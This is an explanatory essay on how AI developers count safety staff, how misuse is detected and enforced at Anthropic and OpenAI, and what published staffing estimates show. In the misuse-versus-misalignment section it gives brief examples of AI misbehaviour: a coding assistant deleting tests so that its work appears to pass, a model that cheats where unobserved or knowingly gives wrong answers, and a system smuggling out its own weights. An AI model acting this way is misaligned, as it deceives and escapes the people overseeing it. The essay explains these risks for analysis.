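# Should trust-and-safety and misuse-prevention staff count in AI developers' safety totals?

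## What is a safety total, and what kinds of work go into it?

A safety total is the number of people, or the share of staff, that an AI developer devotes to safety. Developers cite their own totals, and critics cite them in response. A total can include very different jobs, such as running experiments on how a model learns and reading the chat logs of a suspected scammer. Whether both should be counted together depends on what the reader wants to use the total for.

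One such figure came up in court in May 2026, in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its chief executive Sam Altman, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit purpose to which he had donated. The witness was Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee and sits on the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, though not on that of the for-profit company. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, Lopatto and Field reported in their live coverage of the trial for the technology site The Verge. Under the headline *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*, Field listed the groups that Kolter had described:

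- Safety systems works on guardrails, which keep a model from producing harmful output, and on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can and will do.
- Preparedness deals with OpenAI's preparedness framework, a written policy for models that could help cause severe harm.
- Alignment helps train models in ways that "align with human values".
- Model policy develops the model spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave.
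- Other teams focus on investigations.

An alignment researcher and an investigator may do very different work, but Field gave no split by team. The 200 in the post could be mostly researchers with a few investigators, or mostly people who build and run filters. It is also unclear from one paragraph about spoken testimony whether Kolter meant only employees, and whether someone who works on safety one day a week counts.

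Team names are a poor guide to the work people do. OpenAI used to have a seven-person "mission alignment" team, whose members an outsider could easily have counted as alignment researchers. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, their job was to promote the company's stated mission, that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work) should benefit everyone. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, joined OpenAI in 2017 to do safety research and is now its "chief futurist", thinking about the effects of AI on society, the economy and national security. He could reasonably be counted in the 200 or left out.

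Work can also continue after a company dissolves the team that did it. OpenAI dissolved its superalignment team, which had studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and its AGI readiness team. Kolter testified that other teams now do some of that research, but Field did not report how much.

### Misuse and misalignment

Most of the disagreement about what to count comes from a distinction between two sources of harm, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is harm that a person does by using a model for a harmful purpose, as when someone has a chatbot write emails from a fake bank. Misalignment is harmful or unintended behaviour that comes from the model itself, without a user asking for it. A small example is a coding assistant that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work.

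*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment. The paper's example of misuse is a hacker who gets an AI system's help to attack critical infrastructure. Its example of misalignment is a system that gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though the system knows they are wrong.

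Their definition of misalignment is narrower than the one above. It covers only harm that the system causes "knowingly", against the developer's intent. They use "knowingly" broadly, to include biases that a model picked up in training and cases where training has taught the model that a harmful action is good. They classify honest errors separately as mistakes, such as when an AI agent running a power grid overloads a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They also treat structural risks as a separate category. These arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one of them is at fault.

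Shah and colleagues sort risks this way because the risks need different remedies, and staff spend their time working on those remedies. Against misuse, a developer tries to keep dangerous capabilities away from bad actors. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, watches for abuse, restricts some capabilities to vetted users, and protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft. Against misalignment, researchers look for better ways to check a model's work, including work that people could not judge unaided, and then train the model on the results. In case that fails, they add defences that treat the model as an untrusted insider.

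Monitoring and limits on access appear in both lists, and Shah and colleagues warn that real cases may mix the categories. They imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights.

Still, reducing one danger can leave the other untouched. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that an AGI that does what people want would still carry a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, because some people want terrible things. It also argues that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. These are arguments about future systems, not measurements of present ones, but even today a scammer posing as a bank is best served by an obedient model.

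According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include possible loss of control. It puts systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, in a third category.

### The jobs

Alignment research studies how to make AI models pursue what their developers and users intend, and how to detect when they don't. A researcher who catches a coding assistant cheating by deleting tests might change its training until it no longer appears to do so. The researcher then has the harder task of finding out whether the assistant has stopped cheating or has learned to cheat where nobody looks.

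Misuse prevention means building defences against harmful users. For example, an engineer might collect requests for fake bank emails and use them to train a classifier, a model that labels inputs or outputs, such as by flagging likely violations of the usage policy. The usage policy is the developer's published rules on what people may do with its models. It is easy to confuse with a document like OpenAI's model spec, which describes how the model should behave, and a "policy team" might write either.

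Trust-and-safety operations is the daily running of those defences. For example, an analyst reads some of the conversations from an account that the classifier has flagged, concludes that the user is running a scam and closes the account. Operations staff are the people who do this work, including analysts, reviewers, investigators and policy managers.

Trust and safety is the work of setting rules for a product's users and finding and acting on those who break them. The field grew up around online platforms long before chatbots. The Atlantic Council's *Scaling Trust on the Web* (2023) says that no single definition holds for all audiences, and it quotes several. One treats trust and safety as "an umbrella term to describe the teams at internet companies" that protect users. Another defines it as "the study of how people abuse the internet to cause real human harm", which would include university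 researchers. Only the definition based on teams is useful for counting a company's staff.

Even then, the boundary is unclear. Badiei, Feerst and Sullivan, in *Toward a Common Baseline Understanding of Trust and Safety Terminology*, describe how an industry partnership compiled a glossary for the field in 2023. They found that safety issues are often also privacy or security issues, and they dropped terms such as "data protection" because the privacy profession already had its own glossary. Companies also differ on whether they put trust and safety in the legal department. For AI developers, the boundary with security is unclear too. Shah and colleagues count the protection of model weights among the defences against misuse, but Kolter's list, as Field reported it, includes no security team.

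Trust and safety also covers more than operations. The Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), a membership body, profiles twelve functions in its *Key Functions and Roles*, and operations is one of them. The others include engineers who build enforcement tools, data scientists who measure how often users break the rules, lawyers, staff who answer police requests, and investigators who trace networks of abuse. TSPA wrote the list with content platforms in mind, so parts of it, such as support for advertisers, fit an AI developer badly. But the list still shows that trust-and-safety teams do more than remove content.

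Shulruff and Menking (2026), in *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, make the same correction more bluntly, saying that most trust-and-safety professionals are not content moderators. Their interviews with 47 current and former professionals cannot establish that, because they set out to talk to middle and senior staff. They also use "professionals" to mean people employed by technology companies, whereas many moderators work for outside contractors. If those workers were included, moderators might well be the majority.

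Large companies may not have a single trust-and-safety team to count. TSPA's *The Purpose and Role of T&S Teams* points out that an organisation with several products can run several trust-and-safety groups with different missions. It gives the example of Google, where the approach for search differs dramatically from the approach for ads. An AI developer that sells a chatbot, a coding agent and raw access to its models could also have several groups.

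### Headcount, full-time equivalents and contractors

Suppose everyone agreed on which jobs are safety jobs. The total would still depend on the unit.

A headcount counts each person as one, no matter how much of the week they work on safety. A full-time equivalent (FTE) count adds up part-time contributions, so two people working half time count as one. A count of employees leaves out outsourced reviewers, who review content for a developer but are employed by a contractor. Dividing any of these figures by the size of the company gives a share of the workforce.

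A hypothetical developer has 2,000 full-time employees. Eighty work only on safety, and another 40 spend a quarter of their time on it. A contractor also supplies 100 full-time reviewers.

| Way of counting | People | Share of 2,000 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Employees, by headcount | 120 | 6% |
| Employees, in FTE | 90 | 4.5% |
| Employees and outsourced reviewers, by headcount | 220 | 11% |

Every row describes the same company on the same day. The 11% is slightly too high because it counts the reviewers in the numerator but not in the denominator. Including them in both brings the total to 2,100 people and the share to about 10.5%. Contractors especially affect the count for operations. TSPA notes that when a platform outsources moderation, its operations team often manages the vendor. A single vendor manager on the payroll may therefore oversee a hundred reviewers who are not on it.

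A safety share can also fall without any cut to safety staff. If the invented company hires 2,000 salespeople and nobody in safety leaves, its share by headcount drops from 6% to 3%. A critic could say the company has halved its commitment, and the company could reply that it has cut nothing. It helps to know whether a speaker means the share, which reflects priorities, or the headcount, which reflects capacity.

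### Who uses a safety total

Companies and their officers use safety totals to show that they take safety seriously. Safety was an issue in Musk v. Altman, where Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none, as Piedmont Exedra reported. (The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.) A total of 200 safety staff would only partly answer an accusation like Molo's, because a company can employ that many and still skip a review.

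Journalists tend to read a total as a measure of priorities and watch for changes in it, which is why the closing of a seven-person team made news. Investors are more likely to be thinking about lawsuits, bans and scandals, so a well-staffed enforcement team may be worth more to them than a brilliant research group. Regulators want to know whether a company has the people to do what the law or its own promises require. They may also care less about numbers than about authority, which a headcount doesn't measure. For example, Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed.

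Job seekers perhaps have the most practical interest in what a safety total includes. Someone with a doctorate in machine learning who hears that a developer has "200 people" working on safety may picture 200 colleagues working on alignment. Someone who has spent ten years investigating fraud rings may picture something else, and one of the two is probably wrong.

All of these readers get the same number and guess which jobs it includes. Kolter's figure doesn't show whether operations staff at AI developers outnumber researchers many times over, as readers might assume from social media, where moderators are numerous. Only a count by type of work could show that.

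There are two separate questions: whether operations staff belong in an AI developer's safety total, and whether developers should report a single total at all. A developer could hold that its operations staff do real safety work and still report them separately from its researchers, much as a hospital reports doctors and nurses separately without suggesting that nurses do not treat patients.

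## How does an AI developer detect and stop misuse, and who does each step?

Suppose a user asks Claude, the AI developer Anthropic's chatbot, to write an email that warns a bank's customers of a problem with their accounts and tells them to log in through a link. The user may be a scammer, or may work for the bank or for a firm that teaches office workers to spot scam emails by sending them fake ones. All three could type the same words, and much of the work of stopping misuse is telling them apart.

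At Anthropic, a team called Safeguards works to detect and stop misuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the team's experts in policy, enforcement, product, data science, threat intelligence and engineering, and their work, from writing the rules to tracing organised abuse. It is the company's own account and gives no error rates, so it is better evidence of what the steps are than of how well they work.

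### Rules, training and tests

Policy staff take the first step, long before the email, by writing the usage policy. They have to settle cases much harder than bank fraud. Anthropic's latest revision took effect on 12 November 2026. It forbids using Claude to build networks of fake websites meant to sway search engines and AI answers, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). It also drops a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by political campaigns. A campaign worker's request that would have broken the rules on 11 November may therefore be acceptable now.

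People do most of this step. Outside specialists in subjects such as terrorism and child safety help them by testing the models with difficult prompts and comparing the answers with the policy. During the 2024 US election, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, helped Anthropic find out when Claude might give outdated voting information. Anthropic then added a banner that pointed users to a reliable source. Mistakes in the rules affect every later step. An overly broad rule leads to penalties for harmless users even if a classifier applies it perfectly. Reviewers also have no grounds to act on objectionable use that no rule covers.

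The next step is Claude's own response to the request. Safeguards staff discuss with the teams that train Claude what it should refuse and how it should handle delicate subjects, so it may decline to write the bank email. It can also mistakenly refuse the security trainer or help a scammer who claims to work for the bank.

Staff look for such errors before a release. They test Claude with clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations. Other models grade its answers, and people check some of the grades. Engineers also learn from the tests what else they need to build. When Anthropic was preparing a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, its testers concluded that spammers could use it to produce and send more spam. Before the launch, the team built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for accounts that showed signs of misuse.

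### The classifier and the response

The first checks on a user's request are automatic. Anthropic runs several classifiers at once during the conversation, each to detect one type of harm. The classifiers are Claude models that engineers have either instructed or specially trained for the task. They handle more text than any team of people could read. Anthropic says they must process trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) without using too much computing power or acting against harmless content.

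Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms, because most users are harmless. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are scams. A classifier that catches 95% of the scams and wrongly flags 1% of everything else will flag 950 scams and 9,990 innocent conversations, so more than nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. Engineers can raise the threshold for flagging, but the classifier will then miss more scams. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1% and the catch rate to 80%, it will flag 999 innocent conversations and miss 200 scams.

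A flag of that quality is a poor reason to ban someone, but it may be good enough for a milder step that does little harm to an innocent user. Anthropic calls one such step response steering. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can change how Claude answers by adding to its instructions. The person asking for the bank email might get general advice on writing to customers. In a narrow set of cases, the system stops Claude from answering at all. Engineers and policy staff decide in advance when this should happen, and nobody needs to be watching when it does.

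OpenAI is automating a similar decision. In late October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which a user appears fixated on violence. OpenAI may also temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

### Patterns, reviewers and investigators

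Some misuse becomes visible only when a person or an automated system looks at many conversations together. A single email to bank customers proves little, but forty versions of it in one evening, each in the name of a different bank, look suspicious.

Anthropic has two automated tools for this. One groups conversations into broad topics, so that staff can see what people use Claude for without reading each chat. The other, hierarchical summarisation, is for uses such as letting Claude operate a computer. A model summarises each interaction, and the system then analyses the summaries to find account-level problems. If the scammer has Claude open a browser and send the emails, this analysis could reveal the pattern. But a summary can leave out the detail that mattered, and a scammer who spreads the work over many accounts may leave no pattern in any of them.

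People matter more at the next step, which OpenAI describes more fully than Anthropic does. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained reviewers look at the exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time. They then dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer review. In the bank example, a reviewer might notice that the user had also asked how to hide where a website is hosted, which a bank employee would have little reason to do.

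TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes OpenAI as saying that "a small team" reviews chats in which users plan to harm others, and that its members can ban accounts. OpenAI gives a good reason for using people: automated systems can pick up signs of trouble without fully capturing intent. But reviewers have only the text and the account's history, and a careful liar can fool them too.

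Investigators handle cases that extend beyond one account. At Anthropic, they work on a threat intelligence team that studies the most severe misuse and looks for what the other systems have missed. They compare suspicious accounts with normal ones, check their findings against outside data and monitor hacker forums. Starting from the bank email, an investigator might find the website it links to and a dozen accounts run by the same group.

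Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company's team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they aren't typical. The cases show that investigators catch serious abuse, but not what share of it they catch, because nobody can count the operations that went unnoticed.

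OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with some AI-generated social media posts and led to a self-described expert community based in Israel. The community's website carried copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. The people running it had tried to hide that they were Russian. OpenAI banned the accounts and found that the campaign appeared to have reached fairly few people.

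### Bans and appeals

If the evidence against the bank emailer is confirmed, Anthropic can warn the user, suspend the account or close it. Businesses that connect their own software to Claude get warnings based on violations across their whole account, so a business is responsible for what all its users do. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists more enforcement actions, partly because OpenAI has more kinds of things to moderate. OpenAI can stop a user from sharing content, block search results, hide a custom chatbot from its store or remove a post from its forum.

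Some of this work happens outside the company. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) mentions that a search provider blocks some web addresses at Anthropic's direction.

A banned user can appeal through a form. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the Safeguards team can then investigate why the account was disabled. The appeal is the security trainer's main chance to explain what the fake emails were for.

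Anthropic publishes totals for bans and appeals every six months. It reported banning 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, August 2025), 1.45 million in the second half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2026), and 11.4 million in the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages in the table are overturned bans divided by appeals.

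| Half-year | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned bans | Share of appeals that succeeded | Child-safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 |

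The shares are approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and may decide an appeal in a later half-year than the one it arrived in.

The 10.6% success rate for appeals probably differs from the error rate for all bans, because only about 3.5% of the banned accounts appealed and they are unlikely to be typical of the rest. Someone who opened 500 fake accounts may not bother to appeal any of the bans, which would make the true error rate lower than 10.6%. But some innocent people also give up and go to a competitor, and reviewers presumably turn down some appeals that deserved to succeed. The bans overturned in that half-year, about 0.4% of the total, are therefore closer to a minimum for the error rate than to an estimate of it.

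The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% is harder to dismiss. Bans and appeals both grew almost eightfold, while overturned bans grew about 25-fold. Anthropic's systems may have made more mistakes as they banned more people, reviewers may have become more lenient, or a different sort of user may have started to appeal. The totals fit any of these explanations, and Anthropic doesn't break them down by the reason for the ban. In six months, Anthropic decided that it had been wrong, or at least too harsh, in banning 42,000 accounts.

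Appeals also reveal only wrongful bans, not the misuse that Anthropic missed. A scammer who escapes detection will keep quiet, and the victims may never learn that a chatbot wrote the email.

### Reports to child-protection bodies

Some violations lead to a report as well as a ban. When Anthropic or OpenAI finds child sexual abuse material, it reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US nonprofit. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police, according to OpenAI's child-safety report for the first half of 2025.

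Software does most of the detection. A program turns each image a user uploads into a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. This takes little computing power and is rarely wrong about an exact copy, but it can't recognise a new image. To find new images, Anthropic uses a classifier, which estimates whether an image shows abuse and so will sometimes flag an innocent picture.

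Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matching and 2,018 from the classifier. Another 193 concerned dangers such as grooming and trafficking, and Anthropic doesn't explain the other 254. Anthropic first mentions classifiers among its methods in the figures for the second half of 2025, when the total rose about eightfold. Classifiers probably don't explain most of that growth, because hash matching still produced 84% of the reports in 2026. Anthropic counted pieces of content until the end of 2025 and reports after that, so the last figure in the table isn't strictly comparable with the others.

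OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the same six months, according to its *Trust & transparency*. That is about eight times Anthropic's number. OpenAI may send several reports about one user or one image, and it also counts follow-up reports that add information to earlier ones, so the ratio is not a reliable way to compare the two companies' staffing or numbers of offending users.

### Deciding whether to call the police

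Banning a user from a product doesn't protect anyone the user is planning to attack, so staff sometimes have to decide whether to tell the police. At OpenAI, reviewers refer a small share of cases for deeper investigation using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

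In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers then had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI's vice president of global policy later described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

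In February 2026 the same person carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The Standard reported that the attack killed eight people and injured more than two dozen. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them only after the attack (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

Accounts differ on who decided against the referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the authorities. In Fortune's (2026) summary, that group decided not to. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* attributes the decision to management. In a lawsuit filed in California in September 2026, the government of British Columbia alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership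 refused (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these allegations.

Neither account suggests that OpenAI had too few reviewers, which matters to anyone who wants to judge a company by the size of its safety staff. If the province is right, the software detected the danger, the reviewers understood it, and a larger review team would have changed nothing. If the reviewers themselves thought the case didn't meet the criteria, the fault was in the criteria or in how they applied them.

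OpenAI explained its caution by citing privacy and warning that reporting too readily can distress a young person and their family, according to Radio Big Boy (2026). False alarms are a risk here too, because many people write about shootings, in fiction or in anger, and very few of them ever shoot anyone. A rule that would have caught this user might also have sent police to the homes of many harmless teenagers. Outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were, because OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history.

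OpenAI has nevertheless changed its rules so that it can treat a threat as serious even if the user does not mention a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. She also disclosed that the banned user had opened another account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning offenders missed. OpenAI found that account only after the shooter's name became public. Sam Altman apologised to the town in April.

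OpenAI has since reported other users, and at least one report had a clearer result. A Florida man told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, and federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. The police checked on the woman and arrested him in May 2026. He later pleaded guilty to three charges, including aggravated stalking, and received eight years' probation, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today report.

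In a less clear case, Brazilian police arrested a farmer after OpenAI passed information to the FBI. They accused him of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son. He spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison and didn't say how many of the referrals led to arrests. Staff handle more cases than this, because they also have to investigate the ones they decide not to refer, but OpenAI hasn't said how many of those there are.

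### Why more bans need not mean more staff

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but that is weak evidence that its enforcement staff grew at all.

If staff spent five minutes on every ban and each worked 1,000 hours in half a year, Anthropic would have needed about 120 people for its bans in late 2025 and 950 for those in early 2026. If software made most of the decisions and a person checked one ban in a hundred, ten people would have been enough in early 2026. Anthropic's totals are compatible with either staff size because they don't separate the bans that a person reviewed from the rest. But the 11.4 million bans in early 2026 work out at about 63,000 a day, weekends included, which makes it hard to believe that people examined most of them with much care.

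Such a jump could have many causes other than new hires. An engineer might improve a classifier or lower the score at which an account closes automatically. A criminal group might start opening hundreds of thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic might have had more users. It also bans accounts for reasons other than harmful use, such as signing up from a country it doesn't serve, and its description of what the count covers has changed over time.

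Automation moves some of the human work to other jobs. Engineers have to build and correct the classifiers, and somebody has to handle appeals from people who think the software got it wrong. At five minutes each, the 52,000 appeals of late 2025 would have taken about four people, and the 398,000 of early 2026 would have taken 33. Anthropic might also use models to sort appeals, which would make these estimates too high. But Anthropic apologises for slow replies on its appeals page and blames a recent launch and a rise in email, so at least part of the process seems to have trouble keeping up.

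OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that one piece of content can lead to several enforcement actions, such as removing the content and closing the account, and that OpenAI counts each one. OpenAI also records warnings as suspensions, so a rise in "suspensions" could consist of automatic warnings that took no staff time.

Ban totals barely reflect the cases that take the most work. When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge user in June 2025, about a dozen employees debated what else to do, but that ban counts the same as a fake account that software closes a second after sign-up.

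## How many people do this work, and how many do alignment research?

No AI developer appears to have published how many of its staff work in trust and safety or how many do alignment research. Outsiders have only a columnist's count, an estimate of the whole AI safety field, some older numbers for OpenAI, and Kolter's figure of about 200. All of these predate Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October ahead of selling shares to the public. None compares operations staff with alignment researchers at the same company on the same date.

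### A count of four companies

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) argued in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that AI companies put far too little into safety compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. According to Mentat's short commentary on the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is about 3.4% of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

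Olson calls this a rough estimate. Mentat objects that she discloses no method and doesn't define a safety role. Readers therefore can't tell whether the 373 include the people who close scammers' accounts. If Olson left out 100 operations staff, adding them would raise the share to 4.3%. If she included 100, removing them to count only researchers would lower it to 2.5%. Her count also leaves out anyone who works on safety for only part of the week.

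The average hides large differences between the companies. Mentat puts xAI's safety team at two or three people and OpenAI's at roughly 200. If Olson used the same numbers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would have about 170 between them. Kolter's testimony agrees with the OpenAI figure, but this is weak confirmation because both numbers may come from the same internal count.

Her percentage may also have gone out of date quickly. The column appeared on 18 March 2026, and three days later news outlets reported that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce that year.

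### An estimate of the whole field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) covers universities, charities and government bodies as well as companies. Its author listed every AI safety organisation they could find and estimated the full-time equivalents at each. These added up to about 600 people in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. The author's estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100.

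The 500 non-technical workers are in policy, governance and advocacy, not operations. Fifty of them work at the European AI Office and 20 at the campaign group Pause AI. Only 20 work at AI developers, ten each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the list has no entry for governance staff at Anthropic.

Most of the technical workers are outside the big companies too. The estimate puts 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta's new superintelligence group, for a total of 90, or about 15% of all technical workers. The UK government's AI Security Institute has 50, more than any of the companies.

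A reader surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked how the author had arrived at them. The author replied that the count covers teams "working full-time on advancing technical AI safety or interpretability" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model). This excludes analysts who review flagged accounts, but the author does count research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. The 600 therefore include some safeguards researchers, who build or test defences against misuse, as well as alignment researchers.

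For each organisation, the author looked at the team page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what they call an intuitive guess. This is reasonable for a small charity that lists its staff online, but it works much less well for a company with thousands of employees and no public staff list. For the companies, the author relied on research agendas and publications, and acknowledged that the count could leave out many people who work on safety only some of the time.

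Readers raised several other objections:

- One thought that Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people, which would make the estimate of 30 at least a quarter too low.
- Another pointed out that the author keeps revising the numbers for past years upwards. If the pattern continues, the current figure could be 50% to 100% too low, and the field would have had 900 to 1,200 technical workers in 2025. The author put the revisions down partly to a longer list of organisations and partly to a cruder model, which assumes that each organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for instance, gets 30 safety researchers in 2010.
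- An academic argued that the estimate really measures the number of people at AI safety organisations. A professor who works on safety in an ordinary computer science department doesn't appear in it. The author agreed.
- A researcher at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought it too generous to the centre, which it credits with 25 people. Perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was relevant.

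The academic expected the omissions to outweigh the overcounting, and that seems right for the companies. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have grown fast, and a research team without its own page is easy to miss. But the author never set out to count operations staff, and none of the objections concerns them.

### OpenAI in 2022 and 2023

The estimate of 15 technical safety workers at OpenAI is the hardest to believe, because OpenAI had about twice as many alignment researchers three years earlier. In 2022 an employee estimated that about 100 of the company's researchers worked on capabilities (making models more powerful), 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. Sam Altman and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, had reviewed a draft, so the numbers were probably roughly right.

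Researchers made up around half of OpenAI at the time, which implies about 290 staff in total. The 30 alignment researchers were therefore about a fifth of the researchers and a tenth of all staff. OpenAI already had a trust-and-safety team, but the employee didn't give its size.

In 2023 OpenAI set up the superalignment team, which had about 20 members, according to an interview with Jan Leike, one of its leaders. Other staff worked on safety outside the team, so this doesn't mean that alignment research had shrunk from 30 people to 20. Much of their work was on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. That work was also commercially useful because it improved the product, and people disagree about how much of it to call alignment research.

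At least seven safety researchers left OpenAI in the six months to May 2024, including Leike and Ilya Sutskever, and the company dissolved the team the two had led. Seven departures are a large loss for a research group of 20 or 30 but would barely change a safety total of 200. The group could have shrunk to 15 by 2025, but that figure is more likely an undercount. According to Kolter, other teams took over some of the dissolved team's research, and an outsider looking at websites and publications could easily miss those people.

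The table gives the usable counts in order of date.

| Date | Count | Source | Method | Operations staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI researchers: 100 capabilities, 30 alignment, 15 policy | An OpenAI employee | Approximate breakdown from inside the company | Out |
| 2023 | OpenAI's superalignment team: about 20 | Jan Leike | Interview | Out |
| 2025 | Whole field: about 600 technical FTEs, 90 of them at four AI developers, and 500 non-technical | *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* | Team pages, LinkedIn and publications, then a guess | Out |
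| March 2026 | About 373 of more than 11,000 employees at four companies (3.4%) | Olson, as reported by Mentat | Undisclosed | Unspecified |
| May 2026 | OpenAI: about 200 | Zico Kolter | Court testimony | Some in (investigations), number unknown |
| Undated | xAI: two or three | Mentat | Second-hand report | Unspecified |

Some people also cite a figure of 650 safety staff at OpenAI, but it isn't in the table because its source is unknown. A broader definition of safety might explain why it is more than three times Kolter's number, but that can't be checked without the source.

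The 2025 estimate and Olson's count have three companies in common. The estimate puts their combined staff at 105, of whom 85 are technical and 20 work on governance. Olson's total is more than three times that, though it adds only a handful of people at xAI. Some of the difference could come from hiring in the months between the two counts, but most of it probably comes from who was counted. Operations staff, engineers who build filters, and people who test models before release could each account for some of it, but we can't tell from either count which of them do.

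### Counting publications

Because headcounts are scarce, some people have measured things that companies do publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) looks at research output, using the titles of 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. One of Google's Gemini models read each title and estimated the probability that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. The author counted a title as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, then fitted a curve to show how each company's share of safety work had changed over time.

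The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell substantially at Anthropic. The author concluded that Anthropic owes its reputation as the safety company mostly to its work around 2023, and that someone judging by recent output alone might rank it level with OpenAI. The companies' uncertainty ranges overlapped or nearly did, so their ranking is less certain than the trends.

Even the trend for Anthropic may partly reflect where the author looked. Anthropic publishes many of its alignment results on a separate website, and a reader listed more than a dozen posts that appear only there. As the company moved work to that site, it would have seemed less interested in safety to anyone looking only at its main blog.

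A more general problem is that companies keep most of their research on improving their best models secret but publish safety research more freely. Suppose a company produces 90 pieces of capabilities research and 10 of safety research, and publishes all of the safety work but only 10 of the capabilities pieces. Half of its publications will be about safety, although safety was a tenth of its research. Google DeepMind, by contrast, publishes a lot of science, such as work on weather or biology, which lowers the safety share of its publications but doesn't show how it divides its effort on chatbots.

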